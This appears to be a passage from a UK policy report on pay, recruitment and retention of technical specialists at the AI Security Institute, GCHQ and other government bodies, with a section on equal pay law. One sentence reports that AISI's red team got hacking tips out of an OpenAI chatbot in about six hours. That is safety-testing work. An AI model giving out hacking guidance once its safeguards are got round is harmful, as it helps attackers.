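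AISI's temporary appointments avoid part of this problem because the company no longer pays the specialist a salary. The specialist may still own shares in the company or hope to return to it, so AISI needs to know about those interests too.

The government can also have a conflict of interest itself when it buys from a company whose models it tests. In January 2026 DSIT chose Anthropic to help build a GOV.UK assistant based on its Claude models. Anthropic said its engineers would work alongside GDS staff, and that it aimed to leave the government able to maintain the system on its own. AISI was testing Anthropic's models at the same time, and both GDS and AISI were then part of DSIT. Anthropic's engineers were not on loan to AISI, so they had no obvious route to its test results. But a serious problem with Claude would have been awkward for DSIT, which was putting it into a public service.

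Later in 2026, Anthropic appointed Matt Clifford, the chair of ARIA, which publicly tested the usual safeguards against conflicts of interest. Clifford told officials in July that he intended to take the job. McDonald (2026), the science minister, told MPs that officials had agreed Clifford could keep both roles if he stayed out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic and did not use ARIA's information to help it.

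The job became public on 2 September. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the minister for AI, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), and asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal. Clifford resigned on 6 September, saying he did not want to distract from ARIA's work.

Clifford agreed to stay until 6 November, under stricter terms, while the government looked for a successor. During that period ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic and had to report to its sponsor department every fortnight. Clifford was not a secondee, and there is no evidence that he misused information. But his case suggests that MPs may object to safeguards that officials accept, even when nobody has broken the rules.

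Outsiders can judge a secondee's conflicts of interest only if they know who the employer is. The Treasury took in 41 secondees between October 2025 and September 2026 but refused to name the companies that had lent them. *Treasury hiding which businesses are placing staff inside it* (Ramsay, 2026) reports that the Treasury said the details would be personal data, although it had released similar information a year earlier. The Civil Service Commission's list names senior secondees but also leaves out their employers.

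## Paying and keeping cyber specialists at GCHQ and the National Cyber Security Centre

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, was losing internet specialists to technology firms more than a decade before AISI opened. It intercepts communications, hacks into targets' computer networks and helps protect British ones, so it wants many of the same people as Google and Microsoft. Its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises government and business on security and manages the response to serious attacks. The NCSC has its own chief executive and a high public profile, but it is not a separate employer.

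### How GCHQ's pay is set

GCHQ's staff are civil servants, but their pay comes from the Single Intelligence Account, a budget that GCHQ shares with MI5 and the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6). The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 exempts GCHQ from the duty to appoint on merit after fair and open competition, so GCHQ can hire specialists without the kind of permission AISI obtained from the Civil Service Commission. Candidates must still pass security vetting.

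GCHQ has less freedom over pay. In the early 2010s it had to work within the government's limits on public sector pay. Ministers said in the *Government response to the ISC Annual Report 2010–11* that each department was responsible for its own policies on recruiting and keeping specialists. But when GCHQ needed a better package for specialists in 2012, the committee of MPs and peers that oversees the intelligence agencies expected its director to discuss the options with the Cabinet Office and the Treasury. GCHQ could evidently design specialist pay but not expand it entirely on its own.

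About 121 of GCHQ's 7,549 staff, or 1.6 per cent, were in the senior civil service in March 2024, which is close to the share in the civil service as a whole. GCHQ therefore does not have an unusually large number of senior posts for specialists.

### The loss of internet specialists

GCHQ's director, Iain Lobban, told the Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the agency, in February 2011 that "internet whizzes" were leaving every month, some for three times the salary and a car. He said he could offer them "a fantastic mission" but could not match what Microsoft, Google or Amazon paid.

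GCHQ recruited 491 people in 2009-10 and mostly met its targets, except for speakers of rare languages. It filled some technical jobs with contractors instead of employees, and told the committee that limits on public sector pay were part of the reason. The 297 contractors cost an average of £145,138 a year each, about 3.3 times the £44,534 for a full-time employee, which is close to the ratio DSIT found in 2025. Contractors made up about 5 per cent of the combined workforce but 15 per cent of its cost.

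Three times the average employee's cost would have been about £134,000. GCHQ was therefore paying contractors roughly what Lobban said technology firms were offering his staff, if those staff cost about as much as the average employee. But Lobban doubted that the best internet specialists were available on contract.

The committee urged GCHQ to do what it could within existing pay limits. It also recommended that the Cabinet Office consider bonuses for specialist skills, as in the United States. In its reply, the government promised to support training and competitions such as the Cyber Security Challenge, but left pay to departments.

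By the following year the losses were worse. Staff with advanced cyber skills were leaving GCHQ at up to three times its average rate of 3.4 per cent, according to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2011–2012*. At that rate, a team of 100 would lose up to about ten people a year. This was a problem for GCHQ because it had few people with these skills and could not easily replace them, though many employers would accept turnover of 10 per cent and ARIA's was higher in 2025-26.

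In 2010-11 GCHQ also spent £23 million on early retirement for 255 other staff, about £90,000 each, to meet its savings targets. Lobban regretted losing some of them but said the departures also gave GCHQ a chance to refresh its workforce. The number of people working on network defence and the analysis of cyber attacks still grew by almost a third in two years, although GCHQ was losing some of the most skilled members of its cyber teams.

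The Chief of SIS told the committee that poor pay was a growing problem at all three agencies. He said that it affected retention, and that people who felt undervalued were also less willing to make an extra effort or take a dangerous assignment. The committee called GCHQ's difficulty in keeping internet specialists "a matter of grave concern" and demanded a new package before April 2013.

### Retention payments and flexible packages

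GCHQ already paid some specialists extra to stay. HRreview's *GCHQ turns to bonuses to retain cyber spooks* reports that a spokesman mentioned a "retention payment system" in 2011, soon after the committee first raised the problem. In The Register's *GCHQ wants to enlarge 'experienced' specialists' packages* (2012), GCHQ said the government had approved its recruitment and retention payments for internet security specialists, but it would not comment on individual amounts. Losses rose after 2011, so the early payments were either too small or went to too few people.

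GCHQ then introduced what it called more flexible reward packages. Lobban told the Intelligence and Security Committee in January 2013 that a couple of people had withdrawn their resignations and others had decided to stay. Some of the fiercest critics of the old system had also reacted well. The committee found this reassuring but thought it was too early to tell whether the packages would solve the problem. Lobban still expected to recruit fewer specialists than he wanted and to lose some of those he had.

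The withdrawn resignations are good evidence that money mattered to some people who were about to leave. They don't show much about how well the packages worked overall, because the head of the organisation reported them soon after the change and gave no new turnover rate.

The committee's account doesn't give the cost of the packages, but an invented example shows why GCHQ might have wanted them to be flexible. If GCHQ had paid 100 specialists an extra £10,000 a year each, and their turnover had fallen from 10.2 per cent to the average of 3.4 per cent, it would have spent £1 million to prevent about seven departures, or £147,000 for each. That is roughly the extra cost of using a contractor instead of an employee for a year and a half. GCHQ could have spent much less by paying only the people most likely to leave, if it could identify them, but this might have encouraged staff to threaten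 to resign to get a rise.

### Recruitment since 2021

GCHQ has grown a lot since then, but it has repeatedly missed its recruitment targets. In December 2023 The Record's *GCHQ shrinks amid recruitment and retention challenges* reported that GCHQ's workforce had fallen to its lowest level in three years. The article cited slow hiring, the pay gap with private employers and the pandemic. The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) shows that staff numbers have since recovered. The report's recruitment figures cover all staff, not just cyber specialists.

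| Financial year | Original target | Reduced target | Recruits | Staff at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021-22 | 739 | | 386 | 7,082 |
| 2022-23 | 820 | 601 | 586 | 7,162 |
| 2023-24 | 1,131 | 911 | 774 | 7,549 |

GCHQ lowered its targets during the last two years because it lacked the capacity to recruit and vet enough people. This explains 219 of the 234 missing recruits in 2022-23 and 220 of the 357 in 2023-24. Higher salaries would not have reduced that part of the shortfall, since GCHQ could not have processed the extra candidates. The remaining 137 in 2023-24 may have more to do with pay, although the committee's figures do not show why GCHQ missed the lower target.

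MI5 came closer to its targets. It recruited 625 people against a target of 602 in 2022-23, and 726 against 797 the next year. The two agencies hire different mixes of staff, and GCHQ probably needs a larger share of engineers.

GCHQ hired 774 people in 2023-24 but grew by only 387, which implies that about 390 people, or 5 per cent of its staff, left. The same calculation for 2022-23 gives about 500 departures, or 7 per cent. These estimates are rough because the staff figures are full-time equivalents, the recruitment figures may not be, and some staff may have transferred to a corporate team that the agencies share. The figures do not show whether cyber specialists still leave faster than their colleagues.

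### What remains secret

GCHQ's total staff costs and its spending on contractors and consultants are secret. The share of its effort that goes into cyber security, which would indicate the size of the NCSC, is also secret. The committee sees these figures but leaves them out of its published reports, on the grounds that adversaries could use them to work out the scale and focus of the agencies' activities. In 2011, however, it published the average cost of an employee and of a contractor.

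The nearest published figure today is the £1.49 billion that the Single Intelligence Account spent on staff pay in 2023-24, or about £89,000 per person across the three agencies' average workforce. The total also covers some people outside the agencies, and may exclude research staff whose pay counts as capital spending. Even an exact average would be a poor guide to specialists' pay, because it would also include linguists, analysts and administrators.

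These reports therefore do not show whether GCHQ pays its best engineers more or less than AISI's £145,000, or whether its retention payments are good value. They do establish that GCHQ could not keep enough internet specialists on its earlier pay, that it introduced better packages, and that its director did not expect these to match private salaries.

### What GCHQ offers besides salary

GCHQ can offer work that would be illegal almost anywhere else, such as breaking into a foreign government's network, which its staff can do with legal authorisation. The amount of this work is also growing. GCHQ met nine of its ten planned milestones for expanding its hacking operations in 2022-24 and cancelled the other.

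Judging by the turnover figures, staff seem to stay for the work. Even when departures were highest, about nine in ten of GCHQ's most skilled cyber staff stayed each year, although some could have earned three times as much elsewhere. But not all of them will have had such an offer, and some may have stayed for the pension or to avoid moving house.

The NCSC's defensive work has closer equivalents in private security companies, but few of them would see as many serious attacks. The NCSC managed 430 incidents in the year to August 2024, 89 of them "nationally significant", according to the National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025).

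GCHQ also takes on students for short placements, 602 of them in the three years to March 2024. This gives it time to assess and train people before technology firms hire them, but the committee's figures do not include how many later took permanent jobs. In 2022-23 the agencies also widened the pool of applicants by no longer requiring candidates to have at least one parent who was British or from an approved list of countries.

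GCHQ's headquarters is in Cheltenham, in the west of England. Specialists who have settled there have fewer similar employers nearby than those in London, which should help GCHQ keep them, though remote work has probably weakened this effect. The location can also put off applicants who would have to move. No published evidence measures either effect.

Lobban suggested in 2012 that GCHQ could recruit and train specialists, employ them for a period and expect to lose them to industry, including to companies it worked with closely. GCHQ might then benefit from having former colleagues there. A year later he said one measure of success would be whether people who had already left came back. GCHQ's entries in the committee's latest report do not include the number of people who have returned.

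Planned departures would be riskier for AISI than for GCHQ. A former GCHQ engineer who improves security at a British bank still serves one of GCHQ's aims, but a former AISI researcher could take knowledge of AISI's tests to an AI company.

In 2013 the Ministry of Defence hoped to recruit young computer professionals who would never leave industry. They would serve as cyber reservists, keeping their civilian careers and doing little of the usual military training. The Chief of Defence Intelligence promised that they would not spend much time "running around ranges with rifles".

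The agencies' joint science and technology programme also gave AISI's predecessor, the government's AI taskforce, specialist help and research funding in 2023-24, and GCHQ helped to plan the Bletchley Park summit. The amount of research funding is secret.

### Cyber vacancies in ordinary departments

Most government cyber specialists work in departments that cannot offer them work on secret operations. The National Audit Office examined these departments' defences in a January 2025 report. Its auditors interviewed officials from the NCSC and the Central Digital and Data Office, cyber staff in departments, and the British Library, which had spent £600,000 dealing with a 2023 attack, Computer Weekly reported. They also used GovAssure, a programme of independent security assessments that covered 72 IT systems in 35 departments in its first year.

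The National Audit Office's *Cyber threat to UK government is severe and advancing quickly* identified skills gaps as the biggest risk to the government's cyber defences. One in three government cyber jobs was vacant or filled by temporary staff in 2023-24. In several departments, more than half of cyber jobs were vacant. The one-in-three figure combines vacancies, which leave work undone, with jobs filled by temporary staff, who can do the work but cost more.

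Seventy per cent of specialist security architects, who design secure systems, were on temporary contracts. The digital and data pay framework had covered them for about three years, which suggests that its allowances were too small, too rare or too slow to compete with contractors' daily rates.

MPs who followed up the study later in 2025 attributed the vacancies mainly to salaries below those in the private sector and recruitment too slow to fill the gaps. UKAuthority's *MPs highlight gaps in Whitehall's cyber resilience* reports that the MPs asked the Cabinet Office to estimate how many cyber vacancies departments needed to fill.

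Civil Service World's *Government must address cyber security staffing shortage, NAO warns* describes a proposed document that would combine standard job profiles and skills assessments with "a competitive pay framework" for all of government. Common rates would make it harder for departments to outbid each other, but would attract people from private companies only if they were high enough.

### The Government Cyber Action Plan

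The government responded with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Government Cyber Action Plan*, published on 6 January 2026. The plan had more than £210 million in funding, though staffing was only one of its five strands. Global Government Forum's *UK government launches cyber profession to bolster public sector IT resilience* reports that the plan named pay and inconsistent career development as problems specific to the public sector. The plan also warned that demand for cyber skills across government was growing faster than supply.

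The main change to careers was a new Government Cyber Profession, which brings specialists from different departments into one professional group. It is meant to help departments attract cyber staff and to retrain existing officials. It could also make it easier for specialists to get a better job in another department instead of leaving government. The UK government also wants larger training programmes to reduce recruitment costs and the use of contractors and other temporary staff.

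The main change to pay came in 2026-27, when the government extended the digital and data pay framework to the cyber profession. Departments can now reward more cyber staff for assessed skill, but only up to the framework's existing £110,000 limit.

The plan's first phase runs until April 2027. With DSIT gone, other departments will have to finish the work. They may also lose the cyber specialists they train to private companies, a problem Lobban described at GCHQ in 2012. Ordinary departments will find it harder than GCHQ to keep these people because they cannot offer GCHQ's work.

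## Judging AISI's recruitment and retention

In 2012 the Intelligence and Security Committee told Parliament how fast GCHQ was losing its most skilled cyber staff. AISI does not appear to have published a turnover rate for its technical specialists, although since at least 2024 it has paid them far more than their grades would normally allow. The public evidence is mainly staff totals, the careers of well-known recruits and the reasons a few people gave for leaving.

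### What would show that the pay worked

Six measures would help to show whether AISI's higher pay brought in the people it wanted and kept them long enough to be useful.

| Measure | A good result | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Posts filled | AISI fills most vacancies at the first attempt | Total technical staff, but not vacancies |
| Quality and origin of recruits | Recruits had, or could get, jobs at leading AI companies | Careers of senior staff and names of some others |
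| Time to hire | Candidates get an offer before they accept another job | Dates for a few senior posts |
| Offers declined | Few candidates refuse because of pay | Apparently nothing |
| Length of stay | Most specialists finish their contracts and some win permanent jobs | Dates of some individual departures |
| Output | Companies and ministers act on AISI's findings | Published research, software and some test results |

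Refused offers would be the most direct evidence of how pay affects recruitment. A candidate who turns down £95,000 can say whether £115,000 would have been enough, or whether the obstacle was moving to London. Even a full record of refusals would leave out people who saw the salary and never applied.

The few public dates are of little use for judging how quickly AISI hires. AISI advertised for a director in early June 2026, and UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported in August that Henry de Zoete had the job. If he applied through that advert, AISI took less than three months to hire him. But the director is on the ordinary senior pay scale, so his appointment doesn't show how quickly AISI hires researchers.

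AISI could release more staffing figures without identifying anyone. In October 2025 a minister gave Parliament the staff numbers, by grade, of another small DSIT unit, which had the equivalent of 29.9 full-time staff in early 2023. The minister withheld the figures for the smallest groups as personal data. Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025) reproduces the answer. An MP could ask for the same breakdown of AISI's technical levels, and for the number of leavers at each level. An information request might be slower. DSIT refused one for its numbers of temporary staff and contractors, saying it intended to publish them later.

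### Growth since 2023

The Frontier AI Taskforce, which became AISI, had 14 researchers in 2023, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*. By March 2026 AISI had more than 100 technical staff, roughly a sevenfold increase in two and a half years, though the later figure may include engineers and programme managers who would not have counted as researchers in 2023. AISI employed about 200 people in June 2026, including policy, operations and other staff, according to its advert for a director.

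This growth is the best evidence that AISI's offer appeals to many technical people. It doesn't show how many posts AISI failed to fill, because AISI has not published a target for each year.

The government's Incubator for AI gives some idea of how hard it was to build a similar team at the time. It opened with 30 employees in November 2023, the same month as AISI. Trendall (2024), in *AI unit grows to more than 40 staff after move to DSIT*, reported that the incubator had filled just over 60 per cent of its planned permanent posts by September 2024. But the incubator builds AI tools for the public sector, so it was not looking for the same people as AISI. A new team may also have unfilled posts because it has only just received the money for them.

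Staff totals also don't show how many people AISI had to replace. To keep 100 specialists, AISI has to hire about 50 people a year if they stay for an average of two years, and about 33 if they stay for three. At ARIA's 2025-26 turnover rate of 17.3 per cent, it would need to hire about 17. If specialists stayed a little longer, AISI could therefore greatly reduce its interviewing, much of which is done by its own researchers.

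### Who joined, and why

AISI has recruited from the companies it tests. Jade Leung led the governance team at OpenAI before becoming AISI's chief technology officer, and Geoffrey Irving led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming its chief scientist. AISI also lists the University of Oxford as a place where Irving or its research director, Chris Summerfield, had led teams.

Younger recruits had good alternatives too. The Star describes Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American computer scientist who studied at Harvard and chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco. Davies leads a team that tries to break the safeguards on AI models. In 2026 the team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

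These examples show that AISI can attract some people whom AI companies would hire, but AISI and journalists are also most likely to mention such people. A fairer test would count how many of the people who joined in a given year had worked at a leading AI company or had an offer from one.

Irving's *Why I joined AISI* is the most detailed account of why a senior researcher moved there, and it gives two main reasons. He thought AI safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, so governments needed to understand the risks. He also thought technical work close to policy was especially short of senior researchers, so he could achieve more at AISI than in a company's safety team. He asked many people for advice, and all but one thought AISI was the better choice.

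He also had a more personal reason. Safety research at an AI company can speed up AI development too. He thought this was often justified but found it "uneasy to live in day to day", and he described working at AISI as a relief.

Irving did not mention pay, but it may still have mattered. AISI published his account to encourage others to apply, so he was unlikely to discuss salary in detail.

### What the recruits produced

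By March 2026 AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models and published its first report on trends in AI capabilities. It had also released Inspect, a free software framework for testing models that outside researchers now use. In April 2026 Anthropic announced its Mythos model but withheld it from the public because of its hacking abilities. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access. It published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely.

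AISI could not have done this without good technical staff. But its output is a poor measure of whether it pays the right amount. The Mythos results depended on Anthropic sharing the model, and AISI might have produced the same results with salaries £10,000 lower, or better ones with salaries £10,000 higher. AISI also shares some findings only with companies and parts of government, so outsiders cannot see all of its work.

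### Who left

Several of AISI's leaders left or changed roles between autumn 2025 and October 2026. The reasons below are those given publicly.

| Person | Job at AISI | Date | Reason given | Next job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oliver Ilott | Founding director | Autumn 2025 | Promotion | Interim director general for AI at DSIT |
| Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist | Announced in May 2026 | Family | Running a new research nonprofit |
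| Adam Beaumont | Interim director | August 2026 | Return to an earlier post | GCHQ |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer | End of September 2026 | Personal circumstances | Vice-chair of AISI, among other part-time roles |
| Brigit Goebelbecker | Strategy principal | By October 2026 | New job | Chief executive of the Cooperative AI Foundation |

The changes of director have little to do with retention. Ilott's promotion kept him in charge of AI policy in the same department, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, and Beaumont was appointed only as interim director.

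Irving's departure was a bigger loss. In his leaving statement, *Reflections on AISI*, he called AISI his "favourite job to date" and said he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons. He said he would stay on as an adviser and that his reasons for joining still held. He also thought AISI faced less friction from the rest of government than before, because good results had earned it more freedom.

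Leung had divided her time between AISI and the Prime Minister's office for a year before she stepped back. Markson (2025) reported the arrangement in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* when she took the second job. According to the Cabinet Office, she combined her new government roles with a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

An earlier departure, that of Nitarshan Rajkumar in August 2024, came in a year when AISI's advertised pay still stopped at £135,000.

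None of this shows that anyone left because of pay. People rarely complain about money in a public farewell, so the absence of complaints does not rule it out either. But Irving and Leung both kept a connection with AISI, so they are unlikely to have left on bad terms.

Some less senior staff have also moved to organisations concerned with AI risk. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO* says that Goebelbecker spent two years working with AISI's executive team as it grew "from dozens to hundreds of staff". Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at AISI, joined an American AI safety nonprofit, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Tom Reed, who worked on testing models before their release, moved to a think tank and then became a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast. These people are easy to find because their new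 employers publicise them, so they may not be typical, and an engineer who joined an AI company might go unnoticed.

### Competition from nonprofits

Other members of AISI's alignment team went with Irving. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that Irving's nonprofit launched in June 2026 as Sequent. It later became Resolution. Resolution's launch announcement names Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from AISI among the founders, and says more researchers from the same team were joining. Including Irving, AISI lost at least five people, or up to 5 per cent of its technical staff, to one new organisation.

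Irving's family reasons for moving do not explain why the others left. Resolution has its main office in Berkeley but also lets researchers work from London, so some of them may not have had to move. The founders wanted to bring many approaches to alignment together in one large organisation, automate much of the research, and stay independent of AI companies. Their wish for independence explains why they did not join a company, but not why they left AISI, which is also independent of the companies.

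Scale is a better explanation. Resolution planned to employ 40 to 80 people within two years and to raise $100 million to $150 million initially, about £74 million to £112 million at the exchange rate The Star used. AISI's whole budget was £66 million a year in mid-2026, which had to cover cyber-attacks, biological weapons and several other subjects as well as alignment. Resolution has not published its salaries, and much of its money will go on computing power, so its fundraising does not show that it pays more than AISI.

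The usual argument for accepting AISI's lower pay is that companies would have candidates work on commercial products. AISI cannot make that argument against a well-funded nonprofit such as Resolution, which works on the same risks. Irving wrote that when he left DeepMind he had underestimated how much useful safety research could happen outside AI companies. As more organisations like Resolution appear, AISI will have to compete with them on both mission and pay.

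Resolution's founders admitted that experienced researchers were already scarce and that they might be "attempting to recruit the same people" as other groups. They planned to hire few researchers who needed a lot of mentoring. AISI may therefore find it easier to retain promising younger staff than to retain their supervisors.

### Signs of strain at the top

AISI's difficulties seem greatest in its most senior technical jobs. In his farewell, Irving invited experienced research directors to "come and do my job". The following month AISI advertised for a new co-leader at £230,000 to £240,000. In its *Chief Research Officer* advert, AISI asked for a significant body of original research on advanced AI and experience leading large technical programmes.

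The bottom of that range is 59 per cent higher than the £145,000 paid at Level 7, the top of AISI's published technical scale, and £56,000 above the threshold for Treasury approval. The advert also offered a pension contribution of £66,631, bringing the minimum package to almost £297,000. DSIT needed the Chief Secretary's agreement before advertising, so ministers had probably accepted that £145,000 was not enough for this job.

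AISI expected the chief research officer to stay for at least one year, compared with three for the director. Neither period is binding. The shorter one may be a concession to researchers who do not want to commit to government for long. The Star reported that some AISI staff describe their work as a "tour of duty".

AISI may not have filled the post of chief research officer, who was supposed to lead the institute jointly with the director. In August it announced a director, de Zoete, who had advised the government on AI and founded a technology company, and a chief strategy officer, Nate Burnikell, who had spent a decade in government departments. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote to the Prime Minister as AISI's directors in November. If the research post was still vacant then, AISI had gone several months without replacing its chief scientist, despite offering a salary well over £200,000.

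AISI's website also shows the turnover of leaders. In late 2026 its careers page carried testimonials from two senior researchers, Irving and Professor Yarin Gal, and described both as former staff. The page listed no open technical roles. AISI may have filled its posts, it may have paused hiring after moving to the Cabinet Office, or the list may have been out of date, like other parts of the website.

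The signs are less clear below the most senior jobs. The Star called recruitment "a challenge" in May 2026, and in July AISI advertised for an official to work on pay and retention. An organisation that has recently grown to 100 specialists would want someone to do that work even if few were leaving.

### Why the effect of pay is hard to isolate

Besides higher pay, AISI's technical jobs offered access to unreleased models, a large supply of computing power and, in many cases, visa sponsorship. For an American researcher without the right to work in Britain, the visa mattered more than any allowance. Most other government technology jobs offered none of these other benefits, so a simple comparison with them would attribute the combined effect of the pay and the benefits to the allowance alone.

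Fixed-term contracts make retention figures hard to interpret, as they do at ARIA. AISI would need to count people who resigned early separately from those whose contracts ran out. Even then, someone may have stayed the full 24 months only because the contract was about to end anyway.

Model access, one of AISI's other attractions, also became less dependable in 2026. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* describes the Prime Minister facing questions in Parliament after the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. A researcher who joined to test such models would have had a reason to reconsider, regardless of salary.

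The break-up of DSIT may also affect AISI's recruitment and retention. The Institute for Government says that DSIT had trouble recruiting senior staff after an earlier reorganisation gave it responsibility for digital government. If resignations at AISI rise in early 2027, the cause could be the break-up, the declining real value of AISI's pay or the end of the first large group of contracts.

Meanwhile, jobs that came with shares in AI companies became far more valuable. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, sold a stake in Anthropic after he joined to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion in early 2023, and by May 2026 The Star was reporting that it could soon be worth $900 billion. A researcher who chose AISI over a job with shares in such a company may have given up far more than they expected. AISI's pay could therefore have become less competitive even if it kept up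 with inflation.

### A comparison that could separate them

AISI could in principle test the effect of pay by randomly offering Level 4 candidates either £85,000 or £95,000 and comparing how many accepted. If 60 per cent accepted the lower offer and 70 per cent the higher one, AISI would need about 350 candidates in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. At 80 offers a year, the experiment would take almost nine years. AISI would also be paying people differently for the same work by chance, which staff would reasonably resent.

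Using existing staff records would be more practical. Until July 2026 AISI and GDS belonged to the same department, and both employed software engineers and other people with similar skills, but AISI paid them much larger allowances. The department could compare how many of each organisation's engineers were still there after 18 months, which is before most of AISI's fixed-term contracts end. It would need to match the engineers by experience and contract length, and leave out anyone on a sponsored visa.

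If AISI kept more of its engineers, the reason could still be its mission. Its policy and finance staff could help to answer that, because they share the mission but do not get the allowance. Here is an example with invented figures for the share of staff who remain after 18 months:

| Staff | AISI | GDS | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 80% | 65% | 15 points |
| Non-technical staff | 78% | 70% | 8 points |

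AISI does better at retaining both engineers and non-technical staff, but its advantage is seven points larger for engineers. Those seven points probably overstate the effect of pay, because they also reflect any difference in how much the two groups value the mission and working conditions. Access to unreleased models, for example, probably matters much more to an engineer than to an accountant. The figure would still give ministers a rough upper limit on how much the allowance improved retention.

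The same method would work for recruitment, using the share of offers that candidates accepted in each organisation. It would be less useful for AISI's most specialised researchers, because GDS has nobody comparable. For them, AISI would have to rely on what candidates and leavers said, ideally several months after their decision, when they had less reason to be tactful.

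## When specialists earn more than their colleagues and managers

The job of leading AISI's work on technical pay was advertised in July 2026 at a salary of £44,620, at least £20,380 less than the pay lead's technical colleagues would earn.

Without the technical allowance, some of those colleagues would earn less than the pay lead. A Level 3 specialist has a base salary of £39,850 and is probably a grade below the pay lead. The AI Security Institute put the pay lead's pension contribution at £12,926, compared with £11,545 at Level 3. With the allowance and pensions included, the specialist's package is still worth £19,000 (33 per cent) more than the pay lead's.

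A Level 4 specialist is probably a senior executive officer, the same grade as the pay lead, but earns at least £85,000, nearly twice the pay lead's salary. That is also more than any Grade 6 manager could earn on the department's ordinary scale, which had a maximum of £79,440 in DSIT's *2026-04-30 Organogram (Junior)* (2026).

### Specialists who out-earn the person in charge

Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, earned between £230,000 and £234,999 in September 2025, according to the Cabinet Office list of high earners. He was in the same £5,000 pay band as the chief of the defence staff and one band above the head of the civil service. The ordinary pay range for his grade, deputy director, now ends at £117,800.

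AISI's former director, Ollie Ilott, was by then in charge of AI at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) as interim director general, two grades above Irving. DSIT gave Ilott's salary as £135,000 to £140,000 a year, which was at least £90,000 less than Irving's. DSIT later offered up to £174,000 for the permanent job, which involved leading 500 staff and overseeing AISI, as Dunton (2026) reported in *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*.

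Irving's salary shows that the government will pay more than £200,000 for scientific leadership, not just for running large technology programmes. It also explains why AISI offered a similar salary for a chief research officer in 2026.

Specialists elsewhere in government also earn more than the head of their organisation. These examples come from the same list:

| Organisation | Specialist | Pay | Person in charge | Pay |
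|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT | AISI's chief scientist | £230,000 to £234,999 | Permanent secretary | £174,000 to £179,999 |
| NHS Blood and Transplant | Consultant haematologist | £210,000 to £214,999 | Chief executive | £180,000 to £184,999 |
| Environment department | Senior commercial specialist | £185,000 to £189,999 | Interim permanent secretary | £174,000 to £179,999 |

Seven doctors at NHS Blood and Transplant earned more than its chief executive. The commercial specialist was one of nearly 30 people on the list who had accepted a much smaller pension in return for a higher salary, so the gap in total pay was smaller than the gap in salary.

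Specialists and managers work in different labour markets, so managers need not earn more than the people they manage. Emran Mian, DSIT's permanent secretary, told candidates for the director general job that he was not looking for "the most technical person in the room". But most civil servants can get a large pay rise only through promotion, and may resent colleagues who get one without being promoted.

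### When a pay gap becomes an equal pay claim

The law does not require an employer to pay specialists and generalists the same. An equal pay claim under the *Equality Act 2010* depends on sex. The claimant compares their terms with those of someone of the opposite sex who does equal work for the same employer.

Two people's jobs count as equal work if they are broadly similar, if a job evaluation scheme has rated them as equivalent, or if they are equally demanding, for example in skill and decision-making. The employer must then pay both people the same unless a "material factor" explains the difference, according to *Next successfully appeals equal pay ruling* (2026), the law firm Lewis Silkin's account of a recent case.

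To use this defence, the employer must prove that the factor caused the difference in pay and does not involve treating the woman less favourably because of her sex, under section 69 of the Act, *Defence of material factor* (2017). The factor must also be a material difference between the two people's cases, according to *Part 5 Work* (2012), the part of the Act that covers employment. If the factor puts women at a particular disadvantage, the employer must also show that the pay difference is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

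In *Perkins v Marston (Holdings) Limited* (2025), the Employment Appeal Tribunal ruled that employers do not have to meet a higher than usual threshold of precision or persuasiveness to prove that a material factor explains a pay gap. A woman who earned less than three male colleagues had challenged an employment tribunal's finding that three material factors explained the difference.

### How far market rates can justify the difference

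The British case most like AISI's is Rainey v Greater Glasgow Health Board, from 1987. The health service in Scotland was setting up its own artificial limb service and hired experienced staff from private contractors. It let them keep their private sector pay but paid Mrs Rainey, who joined directly, the lower health service rate. The House of Lords accepted the difference because the new service needed the contractors' staff to get started.

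In Enderby v Frenchay Health Authority (1993), a speech therapist compared her pay with that of pharmacists and clinical psychologists. Most speech therapists were women, while men held most of the senior posts in the other two professions. The European Court of Justice ruled that a shortage of candidates could justify higher pay, but that national courts had to decide how much of the gap the shortage explained. If a shortage explains only £6,000 of a £10,000 gap, the employer needs another reason for the remaining £4,000.

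Employers cannot always justify unequal pay by pointing to market rates. In Ratcliffe v North Yorkshire County Council (1995), the council had cut the pay of its school catering staff, nearly all women, to compete with a private contractor. The House of Lords rejected the council's defence because the low market rate reflected the fact that women did the work.

The latest major ruling concerns the retailer Next. Solicitors Journal's *Next Retail v Thandi* reports that 3,540 shop workers brought the case and had already established that their work was equal in value to that of Next's warehouse staff. The shop workers earned 92p an hour less in basic pay than the warehouse staff. Women made up 77.5 per cent of the shop workers, and men made up 52.8 per cent of the warehouse staff, according to Scottish Legal News' *Employment Appeal Tribunal allows Next's appeal against equal pay claims*.

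In 2024 an employment tribunal rejected Next's defence on basic pay. According to Blake Morgan's *What next workers equal pay claims succeed against Next*, the tribunal found that Next could have afforded to pay the shop workers more but had put saving money first, and the tribunal was wary of market rates that might reflect old prejudices about men's and women's work.

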